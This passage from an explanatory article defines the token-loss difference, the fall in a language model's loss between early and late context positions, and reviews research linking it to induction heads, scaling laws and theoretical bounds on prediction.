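# Falling loss across the context as a measure of in-context learning

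## How the fall in loss across a text is measured

The token-loss difference measures how much better a language model predicts the later parts of a text than the earlier parts. It equals the model's average prediction error at an early point in many texts, by convention the 50th token, minus its average error at a later point, by convention the 500th. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), under the name "in-context learning score", as a simple measure of how much a model learns from the text it is given. They used it to study which parts of the network are responsible for this learning. Later researchers kept using the measure but disagreed about what it means.

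### Tokens, loss and context

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and "The Dursleys" took up four, the last being "leys". To measure a model, a researcher feeds in an existing text and checks, at each point, what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

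The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so a lower loss is better. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.05 gives about 3.0. A model that spread its probability evenly over 65,536 tokens would have a loss of 11.1 on every one of them. Whenever the probability of the right token doubles, the loss falls by 0.69 nats, whether the probability went from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

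The context of a token is everything that precedes it in the sequence, and its context position is its place in that sequence, counted from the start. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to lower the average loss over a very large body of text. The weights then stay fixed, but the model's predictions can still change over the course of a document because they also depend on the context. For example, a surname that never occurred in training is nearly impossible to predict at its first mention but may be quite predictable at its fifth. This is in-context learning in the broadest sense, which *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to use information in a prompt or sequence without updating the model's parameters (its weights).

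### Attention heads and induction heads

The models are transformers, which build up a representation of each position in the text through a series of layers. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position's representation. Each layer has several heads working in parallel (twelve in the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained), and heads in later layers can use the output of heads in earlier layers.

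An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token A appeared earlier in the text followed by token B, and A appears again, the induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat on the mat" more likely. The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B also contains information about A. The second, the induction head itself, attends to positions where this copied information matches the current token. A standard transformer needs two layers for this because a head compares only the current position with each position it might attend to, and without the earlier copying step, the position of B would contain no information that A came before it.

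Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. They generate 25 random tokens, repeat the string four times, and measure how much a head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. A separate test checks that the head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to. Using random tokens prevents a head from scoring well merely by favouring plausible continuations. A longer context holds more earlier occurrences for the head to match, so an induction head should help more at position 500 than at position 50. How much of the measured fall in loss this explains has to be tested.

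### Two conceptions of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues observe that the literature conceives of in-context learning, and measures it, in at least two importantly different ways.

One sense of in-context learning comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In this sense, it means doing a specific task after a few worked examples in the prompt, such as translating an English word into French after seeing other English words with their translations. Brown and colleagues compared a few-shot condition, typically with 10 to 100 examples, a one-shot condition with a single example, and a zero-shot condition with only an instruction. On CoQA, a test of question answering in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. In-context learning in this sense is measured by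 few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers, or a similar score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measure it with prompts that contain ten input–output pairs and an eleventh input, over 19 tasks with 100 prompts each. Brown and colleagues say, in a passage quoted in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, that their terms leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training.

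The other conception does not involve tasks and defines in-context learning as the fall in a model's loss as it receives more context, whatever the text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) plotted the loss of their models at each position in contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. They found that, for a model of a given size, loss fell roughly as a power law of position. They offered two possible reasons, power-law correlations in language or some general feature of the architecture and its training, and did not decide between them.

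Olsson and colleagues adopted the second conception because it is more general and does not depend on anybody's choice of tasks. They noted the drawback that it does not isolate any specific behaviour. The average combines everything the context can supply, including the topic, the author's style, the names of the characters and a sentence that recurs word for word. They assumed that general loss correlates, on average, with performance on specific tasks, but Yin and Steinhardt later challenged that assumption.

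### Computing the token-loss difference

The procedure in Olsson and colleagues' work has four steps.

1. Select a fixed set of texts. They drew 10,000 examples at random from their dataset, each 512 tokens long, and kept the same set for every model and every stage of training.
2. Run the model on each text and record the loss on every token, which comes to some five million losses per model.
3. At each context position, average the losses over all 10,000 texts. The result is the loss-by-position curve, a list of 512 averages.
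4. Subtract the average at position 500 from the average at position 50.

If p(i, j) is the probability that the model gave to the token actually present at position j of text i, and N is the number of texts, then

L(j) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(i, j)

token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

Position 500 is near the end of a 512-token text. Position 50 is near the beginning, but late enough that the earlier tokens have established basic facts such as the language and the type of document. If the measurement started before these were clear, the fall in loss would mostly reflect the model identifying the text as, for example, English prose or computer code. Olsson and colleagues say that they chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily" and that other choices do not change their conclusions. In one check, they replaced position 500 with position 8,192, the last in their models' context window, and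 varied the other position.

Suppose a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at position 50 and 2.6 nats at position 500. The token-loss difference is then 0.4 nats. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of e^−3.0, or about 0.050, and a loss of 2.6 to e^−2.6, or about 0.074. The typical probability of the right token is therefore e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high at the later position.

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, because averaging logarithms and then exponentiating gives a geometric mean. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 in one text and 0.02 in another, the geometric mean is 0.1, while the ordinary mean is 0.26. Tokens that the model considered very unlikely therefore have a large effect on the average. The average also doesn't show how the gain is distributed across texts. A difference of 0.4 nats could come from a modest improvement in every text, or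 from an improvement of 4 nats in one text out of ten and none in the rest, as might happen if a tenth of the texts repeated themselves at that point.

The calculation compares losses on different tokens, such as those at positions 50 and 500, so it relies on those tokens being about equally hard to predict apart from the difference in context. Whether they are depends partly on how the researcher cuts the texts. Kapl and colleagues use 10,000 long web documents and keep the same length of text from the beginning of each, so the average at every position covers the same number of documents. If the openings of documents are unusually formulaic or unusually hard to guess, the early average will partly reflect that.

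The order of subtraction differs between papers. Olsson and colleagues define their score as the loss at position 500 minus the loss at position 50, so the model in the example would get −0.4, and a more negative number means a larger fall. Elsewhere in the paper they reverse the order and report positive amounts. Yin and Steinhardt subtract the late loss from the early loss, so that higher numbers are better. They coined the name "token-loss difference" because, they say, most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning. Kapl and colleagues subtract in the same order but keep the older name. Every value below is early minus late, including those from Olsson and colleagues, so a positive value means that the model predicts later tokens better.

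### Variants

The loss at a single position is noisy. Suppose losses at one position vary between texts with a standard deviation of 3 nats. An average over 10,000 texts then has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.04 nats, a tenth of the effect in the example above. Kapl and colleagues smooth out spikes at single positions by averaging over positions 40 to 60 for the early value and 490 to 510 for the late one. Each window holds 21 positions, which would shrink the error by a factor of about 4.6 if the losses were independent. The real gain is probably smaller, because the losses on neighbouring tokens in a text are not quite independent. They also report the two windows separately, since a change in the difference can come from either window, which matters when comparing models.

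The same paper uses bins whose upper limit doubles each time: positions 1–2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on, up to 2,049–4,096 for its largest models. It keeps the early window at positions 40–60 and moves the late one from bin to bin, so it can follow the improvement well past position 500. Wider bins make sense at later positions because the curve flattens, with each additional token of context lowering the loss by less than the one before.

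Olsson and colleagues deal with the flattening by taking the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the position, which measures roughly how much the loss falls when the context grows by a given percentage. Going from position 50 to 500 is 3.3 doublings, so the 0.4 nats in the example amount to 0.12 nats per doubling on average. Unlike a difference between two points, the derivative shows where along the text the loss falls. Olsson and colleagues plotted it over the course of training to check that the abrupt jump they call the phase change was not an artefact of choosing positions 50 and 500.

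Another approach is to fit a formula to the whole curve. If the loss followed Kaplan and colleagues' power law exactly, it would shrink by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in position. In the example it fell from 3.0 to 2.6, so it would reach about 2.25 at position 5,000, a further fall of 0.35 nats. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) fits a hyperbola with three parameters: the gap in loss between the first token and the last, the rate at which the curve bends, and the value at which the loss levels off. The gap is similar to the token-loss difference, but it includes the steep drop over the first few tokens, which the convention of starting at 50 deliberately leaves out. In very long texts, the loss keeps falling towards zero under a pure power law but levels off under the hyperbola.

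The finest-grained version is the "differential loss" in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), which is the change in loss on a token when the model has one more token of context. Unlike the token-loss difference, it compares two predictions of the same token. If the statistics of the text are the same at every position (stationarity), the token-loss difference equals the sum of the 450 single-token changes between positions 50 and 500, with the sign reversed. In the example, each additional token of context then lowers the loss by a little under 0.001 nats on average. Without stationarity, the sum and the difference can differ, because some of the gap between positions 50 and 500 then reflects a change in the kind of text found there.

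## The case that falling loss is in-context learning in general

On the broadest view, the difference in loss between early and late tokens measures in-context learning in general. The model's weights are fixed, so if it predicts the 500th token better than an equally hard 50th token, the improvement must come from the text in between. Any use of that text that improves prediction counts as in-context learning, whether the model is following the topic or copying a phrase.

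Treating falling loss as in-context learning in general also has practical advantages. Researchers can measure it on ordinary text without choosing tasks, and it reflects uses of context that nobody thought to test for. They can measure it from the first steps of training, when a model fails nearly every few-shot task but already has a loss at each position. If general loss tracks task performance on average, as Olsson and colleagues assume, the measure is evidence about specific abilities too.

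### Loss by position in Kaplan and colleagues' models

The measure goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, leaving out the table that turns tokens into vectors. The training text came from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted a power law to the loss by position. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which extended this kind of study to images and video, describes the curve more exactly as a power law plus a constant:

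L(T) ≈ c + a · T^(−b)

T is the position, c is the level the loss approaches, a sets how far above that level the curve starts, and b sets how fast the loss falls. If b were 0.5, for instance, reading four times as much text would halve the remaining distance to c.

Larger models had larger exponents, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that larger models recognise patterns more quickly. They also had lower loss at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text to use. During training, a model learned short-range information before longer-range correlations.

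Two of their comparisons support treating the fall as an ability of the model. One is between transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size running summary. LSTMs with the same training data, context length and number of weights predicted early tokens as well as transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. Both read the same text, so the gap must come from how well each one uses a long context.

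The other comparison involves models trained on contexts of only eight tokens. On the very first tokens of a text, even modestly sized models of this kind did better than the largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to a short-context model's ability to devote all its capacity to those early tokens. Using a long context therefore takes up some of a model's capacity, and a model has to learn to do it.

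The shape of the loss curve also depends on the data. Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether language or architecture explained it. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* helps to decide between the two because it found the same kind of curve for video, frame by frame, but not for images, where the loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. For text, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* assumes that conditional entropy, the lowest average loss any predictor could reach given the preceding tokens, falls as a power law of context length towards a floor. The statistics of the text would then limit how much a model can gain from more context, and how much of that gain it achieves would depend on the model.

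### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues measured the difference throughout training in 34 transformers. The small ones had one to six layers. Half of these had only attention layers, and the other half also had MLP layers, which process each position separately. The researchers trained a further set of small models on internet books alone instead of the usual mixture of web pages, books and code. Six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The remaining models had a modified architecture. The researchers trained each small model on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of it during training, but they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model.

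In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats at first, meaning the typical probability of the right token was less than 1.16 times as high at the later position. The difference then jumped to about 0.4 nats within a short window early in training and stayed there. Its final value was similar in small and large models. Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final difference formed within the window, which implies a starting value of 0.1 nats or less. One-layer models never developed much of a difference.

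The loss curve across token positions also changed. Before the window, the loss largely stopped falling around token 50, two or three sentences into a text, but afterwards it kept falling well past that point. The models had learned to benefit from text further back than the last few dozen tokens.

Three other changes occurred in the same window:

- **Induction heads formed.** Some heads went abruptly from low to high scores on the random-token test. In one-layer models none did.
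- **The loss curve showed a bump.** Training loss normally falls at an ever slower rate. In this window, and nowhere else in training, it briefly fell faster. In the small models, this was also the first point at which the deeper models pulled away from the one-layer model.
- **The models' predictions changed direction.** The researchers took one token from each of 10,000 texts and treated a snapshot's 10,000 losses as a single point in space. Projected onto the two dimensions in which the snapshots differed most, the path of each model through training turned sharply.

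The bump matters because the loss curve averages over so many tokens. Many abilities that people find interesting, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to change the curve visibly. A change large enough to see in the curve probably affects predictions in a lot of ordinary text.

Olsson and colleagues compared the models' losses on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window to see which predictions had changed. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur several times. The models became much better at predicting "leys", the last token of the repeated phrase "The Dursleys". They became worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far been followed by "Dursley" and they now predicted "Dursley" again. Copying would make this prediction worse, but a general improvement in the models' knowledge of English would not. This is only one paragraph,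 and the researchers present it as an illustration.

The timing of the window is somewhat uncertain. In their main account, Olsson and colleagues put it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which they estimate is the first 1 or 2% of training for large models. In their description of the small models, they put it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

This matters because they also changed two training settings on a schedule. They raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at about 5 billion. They conclude that neither change caused the jump, but whichever dates are right, one of the changes falls inside the window or at its edge. The models with a modified architecture are stronger evidence that the schedule didn't cause the jump, because in those models it came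 earlier although the training was otherwise the same.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) looks for the same development in Pythia 12B, a language model with about 12 billion weights, using Kaplan and colleagues' definition of in-context learning. Early in training, the model's loss was uniform across positions, and later it fell slowly with position. The researchers also tested the model on sequences that reproduce only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. During training, the loss on these sequences fell steeply and then rose somewhat. The improvement with position seemed to emerge at the training step where this rise ended, though the researchers treat the link as correlational.

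*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies a two-layer model with two previous-token heads and two induction heads. Earlier work had tracked the formation of this circuit using the scores of its two induction heads and the in-context learning score of the whole network. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies the timing of their formation as a question in its own right.

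### Testing the mechanism by changing the architecture

Two developments that happen at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues tested whether changing when one happened would also change when the other did. Their experiment depends on how induction heads find the right place in a text.

An attention head compares the query vector at the current position with the key vectors at earlier positions and attends most to the positions whose keys match best. In the first layer of a standard model, the key at a position depends only on the token there. The previous-token head copies information about the preceding token into the keys that the induction head uses, so the circuit takes two layers.

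In OpenAI's GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second route to such a circuit. In this route, the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head then attends to the position after each copy. This route also needs two layers.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the standard account in two-layer attention-only models and described the results in a comment published with the paper. He and his colleagues replaced the attention of particular heads with an idealised version and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token preserved 99%. Replacing the induction head's attention with attention to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the current token preserved about 65%,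 and adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. The idealised version therefore describes the previous-token head almost completely, but about a quarter of the induction head's contribution depends on attention that exact matching does not describe.

If the two-layer requirement is what holds back one-layer models, then removing it should give them the missing ability. Olsson and colleagues did this with what they call smeared keys. They replaced the key at each position j with a mixture of its own key and the previous position's key:

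k_j → σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)

Each head has its own learned number α, which the function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1. The head works normally if σ(α) is close to 1, and matches on the previous token, as an induction head has to, if σ(α) is close to 0. A model of any depth can then form induction heads without relying on an earlier layer.

The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change and developed the large token-loss difference, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues report that these results matched what they predicted if induction heads were a main cause of the improvement. If induction heads were only one of several causes, part of the improvement might have come early and the rest at the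 usual time.

The experiment is good evidence that a transformer needs little more than induction heads to show the jump. It doesn't show whether induction heads account for most of the difference in a large model at the end of training. The change in architecture made less difference in deeper models, which can form induction heads without it.

### Disabling attention heads

Ablation measures a head's importance in a trained model by disabling the head and checking how the losses change on the same texts. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 such tests on their small models, one head at a time, and consider them by far their strongest evidence.

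They ran each snapshot twice. In the first run, they recorded how much every head attended to every position. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and kept every other head's attention as recorded. If they disabled a previous-token head, the induction head would still attend to the right place. The test therefore mainly identifies the heads that supply the copied information.

In the small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Disabling an induction head also undid part of the change in the model's loss on individual tokens that had occurred during the phase change.

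For attention-only models, there is a mathematical reason to trust the result. Apart from a rescaling, the scores that the model converts into probabilities are the sum of one term from each attention head and one term that depends only on the current token. Any benefit from earlier text must therefore come from the heads.

Disabling most of the other heads made the difference larger. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of language or the context, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more tokens for which the context helps and increases the difference in loss between early and late positions. A worse model can therefore have a larger difference without using the context better. This doesn't weaken the conclusion about induction heads, because removing them made the difference smaller.

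The case is less clear for small models with MLP layers. The benefit of context may come from heads and MLP layers working together, so removing a head no longer cleanly measures its contribution. An MLP layer might also get the same information from either of two heads, so that disabling one would have little effect. In the four-layer model, the effects of ablation were much less concentrated in a few heads than in the other models. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head changed the difference in loss in the opposite direction from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either result.

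The study included no ablations of the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to test, and each test takes longer, so the total compute grows faster than model size. The most direct kind of evidence was therefore missing for the models people actually use.

### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They graded their evidence separately for two claims, that induction heads cause some of the in-context learning and that they cause most of it. The table gives the grade of their best argument for each claim.

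| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

To bridge the gap, they looked for induction heads in the 13-billion-weight model that do something more abstract than copying. They describe three heads, all of which pass the random-token test:

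- One copies text literally, including a whole repeated passage of *Harry Potter*.
- One helps with translation. Given a sentence in English and then in French and German, it attends to the word in the earlier version that comes next in meaning, even where the word order differs.
- One works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It directs about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. Attending evenly to all the earlier lines would give about 25%.

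"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that these heads apply the same rule to more abstract representations. If A was followed by B earlier, and the model now reads something similar to A, the head raises the probability of something similar to B. For example, earlier layers might represent an English word and its French translation in nearly the same way. A head that matches and copies these representations would then translate. One simple mechanism could therefore explain many uses of context. But the examples cover only three heads, and the researchers could not work out the circuits behind the abstract examples, so the idea is plausible but how often it applies is not established.

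Their other argument for extending the result to large models is continuity. The loss difference, the loss bump, the change in predictions and the formation of induction heads look much the same at every size they tested. They argue that if large models used some other mechanism, these measurements would probably show some sign of the switch. But they also warn against extrapolating over several orders of magnitude, since some abilities appear only in large models. Having only 15 snapshots of each full-scale model weakens the argument further, because changes that happened at different times can easily seem to coincide.

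Olsson and colleagues think the most compelling rival explanation is that the phase change may be the point at which a model learns composition in general. In composition, a head in a later layer uses the output of a head in an earlier one. Induction heads are one example, but many other kinds of composed heads could form at the same time. In a large model, which has room for many heads, these others might together contribute more than the induction heads. This would explain the timing and the failure of one-layer models just as well.

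The smeared-key experiment is evidence against this for small models, because the modified one-layer model showed the jump even though it can't compose heads across layers. The experiment provides little evidence about a 40-layer model, where induction heads could be sufficient for a jump without being its main cause. Separating the two explanations would require disabling a large model's induction heads and measuring how much of the difference remains.

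The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 can also stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. Loss at position 50 keeps falling throughout training, so to keep a difference of 0.4 nats, a model must improve by the same amount at position 500, where its loss is already lower. That improvement may be harder to achieve and may need other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the time of the phase change than at the end of training.

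Some earlier results also fit their hypothesis poorly. One group found that keeping only the nouns in the context could lower the loss, which is odd if the model depends on copying sequences. But this happened only when the group retrained the model on the altered text, and the differences were small. Another group found that LSTMs did better than transformers on artificial data designed to capture one theory of in-context learning, the reverse of what Kaplan and colleagues saw on real text. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the artificial data lacked the structure that transformers use.

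### Every use of context as a kind of learning

Olsson and colleagues chose the broad conception partly for convenience, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) later argued for it on principle in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They propose that any data in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions calls for some kind of in-context learning. They cite the falling loss measured by Kaplan and by Olsson as an early measure that captures the whole range of such learning.

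Their definition depends on what the best possible predictor could do. Let o_1, …, o_t be what a system has observed up to step t, let π* be the best possible policy for choosing predictions or actions, and let 𝓛 be the loss. A sequence task is non-trivial if, averaged over the sequences that the task can produce,

E[𝓛(π*(o_1, …, o_t))] < E[𝓛(π*(o_t, t))]

The policy on the left can use everything observed so far, while the policy on the right has only the current observation and the step number. If the first does better, earlier observations are useful and the task is non-trivial. The second policy is given the step number so that tasks such as producing a fixed sequence, where a system needs to know only how far along it is, don't count as non-trivial.

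The simplest example is a memory task, in which a model receives a piece of information at the first step and has to reproduce it after a delay. If the information is a list of continuous numbers, a model trained on the task can store and reproduce lists that never occurred in training. It has then picked up something new from the context and used it later, with no change to its weights. A researcher can gradually turn this task into something close to a standard few-shot test by adding noise, or by asking which of several items matches an earlier one.

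On this account, few-shot learning is one region of a spectrum. After "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", a model has to work out the relation between the words in each pair and apply it to "goodbye". What distinguishes such prompts is that the pairs are parallel. Language models also adapt to context in ways that don't fit this pattern:

- They follow instructions, sometimes almost as well as they follow examples.
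- They translate better after an introduction that attributes the translation to a masterful translator.
- They do better on some problems after seeing similar problems without the solutions.
- They continue a series of numbers, in some cases combining a trend with a seasonal pattern.
- They learn a later task in a prompt faster than the earlier, related ones.

Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons for treating falling loss across the context as in-context learning in general. The first is that ordinary text constantly requires a reader to use what came before, and they suggest that the more impressive abilities grow out of these basic ones. To understand "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to connect "it" with the trophy. If the last word were "small", "it" would be the suitcase. The sentence introduces two objects and their relation,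 and the reader uses that information to work out what "it" refers to, as in a few-shot prompt but less explicitly. Parallel sentences such as "Alex has a pet snake. Blake has a pet hamster" are even closer to a list of examples.

The second reason is that the abilities may affect one another inside the model. Circuits that copy a single repeated word might later serve more complex tasks, and a model may use some of the same parts to apply a rule whether it learned the rule from instructions or from examples. There is some evidence of partial sharing. Some of the function-vector heads that researchers identify using instructions are the same as those they identify using examples, though most are different. The abilities can also interfere with one another. When the labels on a prompt's examples are swapped, models sometimes ignore the swap, perhaps because the labels' usual meanings influence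 them too strongly. Someone who studied only few-shot learning would have trouble explaining such failures.

The obvious objection is that the definition is too broad. A model uses context to lower its loss both when it makes a verb agree with its subject and when it works out an unfamiliar rule from six examples. Neural networks far simpler than today's could handle subject-verb agreement by 1991. If both abilities count as in-context learning, we can no longer use the term to distinguish models that can work out new rules from those that can't. Olsson and colleagues had accepted a version of this objection when they conceded that their measure does not isolate specific behaviours.

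Lampinen and colleagues themselves ask whether their definition makes the term "in-context learning" vacuous. They reply that a model has learned something from the text if it reads a completely new definition and then uses it to answer questions correctly, which they expect most readers to accept. They consider it a small step from there to a model that connects a pronoun with a character it has just read about for the first time, with no clear point along the way where learning begins.

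This is a good answer to the charge that the term is empty, but it doesn't restore the lost distinction. The two ends of a continuous range can still be very different. Lampinen and colleagues accept this and focus on generalisation. They recommend asking what new things a model can learn from context, how many forms of presentation it can learn them from, and how flexibly it can apply them. For example, a model might learn a rule for whole numbers and then apply it to fractions, or write code for it. They also stress that training on suitable data does not guarantee such abilities. Even a model that counts short word sequences adapts to its context in a basic way, without any interesting generalisation.

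A model that predicts each token from the two before it, as in that last example, uses context, so it meets the broad definition. But it has no more to work with at position 500 than at position 50, so its token-loss difference is zero if the text has the same statistics throughout. Much the same holds for verb agreement and most pronouns. The relevant words are usually in the same sentence or the one before, so a model can normally see them by position 50.

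The measure therefore leaves out much of the spectrum that Lampinen and colleagues describe. It captures uses of context that keep lowering the loss after the first 50 tokens, such as following a topic, keeping track of names and copying earlier passages.

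## The case that falling loss is what any good predictor must show

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that falling loss follows from the training objective itself, whereas the broad view treats it as an ability that a model acquires in training. They argue that any model that predicts text well must show it, whatever its architecture, because earlier tokens help predict later ones. If they are right, the size of the fall depends largely on how much the first few hundred tokens of a text help in predicting the rest.

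### The derivation

Suppose that a fixed random process produces the training texts, each a sequence of n tokens X_1, …, X_n. The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens one after another. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the loss on the text splits into one term per position:

−ln P(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_j −ln P(x_j | x_1, …, x_(j−1))

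The average of the j-th term over all texts is L(j), the value of the loss-by-position curve at position j. Training a model to lower its total loss therefore means training it to lower the sum of L(j) over all positions.

Each term has a floor. Take one particular context, and let q(x) be the true probability that token x comes next and p(x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss in that context exceeds the loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities by

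Σ_x q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q agree on every token that can occur. Averaging over contexts gives

L(j) ≥ h(j)

where h(j) is the conditional entropy of the token at position j given the tokens before it. A predictor that uses the true probabilities reaches the floor at every position at once, so a model can't reach the lowest possible total loss without doing the same.

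It remains to show how the floor changes with position, and for this the text has to be stationary, with runs of tokens having the same statistics wherever they start. Then

h(j+1) = H(X_(j+1) | X_1, X_2, …, X_j)

≤ H(X_(j+1) | X_2, …, X_j)

= H(X_j | X_1, …, X_(j−1)) = h(j)

The inequality holds because hiding the first token from an ideal predictor cannot lower its average loss. The equality after it holds because stationarity lets us shift every token one place to the left. The lowest achievable average loss therefore never increases from one position to the next.

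If a model's loss equaled the floor h(n) at every position n, its token-loss difference would be h(50) − h(500), which doesn't depend on the model. A real model's loss is somewhat above the floor. If it exceeds the floor by e at position 500, the token-loss difference is at least h(50) − h(500) − e, so the loss must fall between the two positions whenever e is smaller than the drop in the floor. The one-layer transformers that never developed much of a difference are consistent with this, because they still predicted poorly late in the text.

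The derivation shows that the lowest achievable average loss cannot rise as the context grows, but it doesn't show how far that loss falls. If every token were independent of the others, it would not fall at all.

### Two coins

A small example shows where a drop in loss can come from. Each sequence consists of flips of a single coin. In half the sequences, the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and in the other half, with probability 0.1. The predictor is given all this information, but not which coin produced the current sequence.

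On the first flip, heads and tails are equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Suppose the first flip is heads. The probability that the sequence comes from the heads-heavy coin is now 0.9, so the probability of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The average loss on the second flip is then

−0.82 · ln 0.82 − 0.18 · ln 0.18 = 0.471

By symmetry, the same holds after a tail. The first two flips agree with probability 0.82. The predictor has then nearly identified the coin, gives probability 0.890 to another flip of the same kind, and has an average loss of 0.346. The first two flips disagree with probability 0.18, and the loss then returns to its starting value of 0.693. Averaged over both cases, the loss on the third flip is 0.408.

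| Flip | Lowest possible average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.471 |
| 3 | 0.408 |
| 4 | 0.366 |
| Very late | 0.325 |

The limit of 0.325 is the loss of a predictor that is told which coin is being flipped. It is above zero because the flips are still random. The loss in excess of 0.325, summed over all flips, is 0.693 nats, or one bit, which is the information needed to identify which of the two coins it is.

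The predictor had models of both coins beforehand and learned nothing about coins in general from the sequence, yet its loss falls by more than half. Loss can therefore fall when a predictor only identifies a known source, whether or not that counts as learning.

### Hidden Markov processes

Riechers and colleagues tested whether trained networks follow the calculated floor. They generated sequences with hidden Markov models because they could compute the floor for such data. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with every move. An ideal observer sees only the tokens and keeps a running estimate of the hidden state. The floor after a given number of tokens is the observer's remaining uncertainty about the next token, averaged over every estimate it might hold and weighted by how likely each estimate is, all of which can be calculated from the generator's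 rules.

| Process | Rule | Lowest possible loss as context grows |
|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | Every token is independent | Constant |
| Golden Mean | Two 1s never occur in a row | Reaches its final value after one token |
| 5-3 Golden Mean | Nothing more than five tokens back matters | Reaches its final value after five tokens |
| Even | Any two 0s have an even number of 1s between them | Falls exponentially, without ever quite arriving |

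The Even process has only two hidden states, but no fixed number of tokens is always enough to identify the current one. If a sequence starts partway through a long run of 1s, the observer can't tell whether the run's length so far is odd or even until a 0 appears.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and two heads on sequences of 100 tokens and averaged the results over 200,000 sequences per process. During training, the loss at each position approached the calculated curve. For coin data, the transformers missed the curve at the first few positions unless each sequence began with a special start marker. They think the marker gives the attention heads something to attend to when there is nothing else.

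None of the processes in the table would produce a large token-loss difference, because by position 50 an ideal predictor has almost nothing left to learn. The loss keeps falling that late only if the data have dependencies without a fixed range or come from a source that takes a long time to identify. Riechers and colleagues give an example of each. The first is a process that generates matching parentheses, where a predictor must track how many are still open. The second is a mixture of sources, called non-ergodic, such as the two coins above.

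### Dursley, Wonka and the training bump

Internet text is a mixture of very many sources, and each document has its own author, subject and cast of characters. Riechers and colleagues studied a simplified mixture of two books. Half of their artificial sequences mention "Mr. Dursley" at intervals among filler words, and the other half mention "Mr. Wonka". A predictor has to split its probability between the two names until the first one appears, and can then be confident about every later name.

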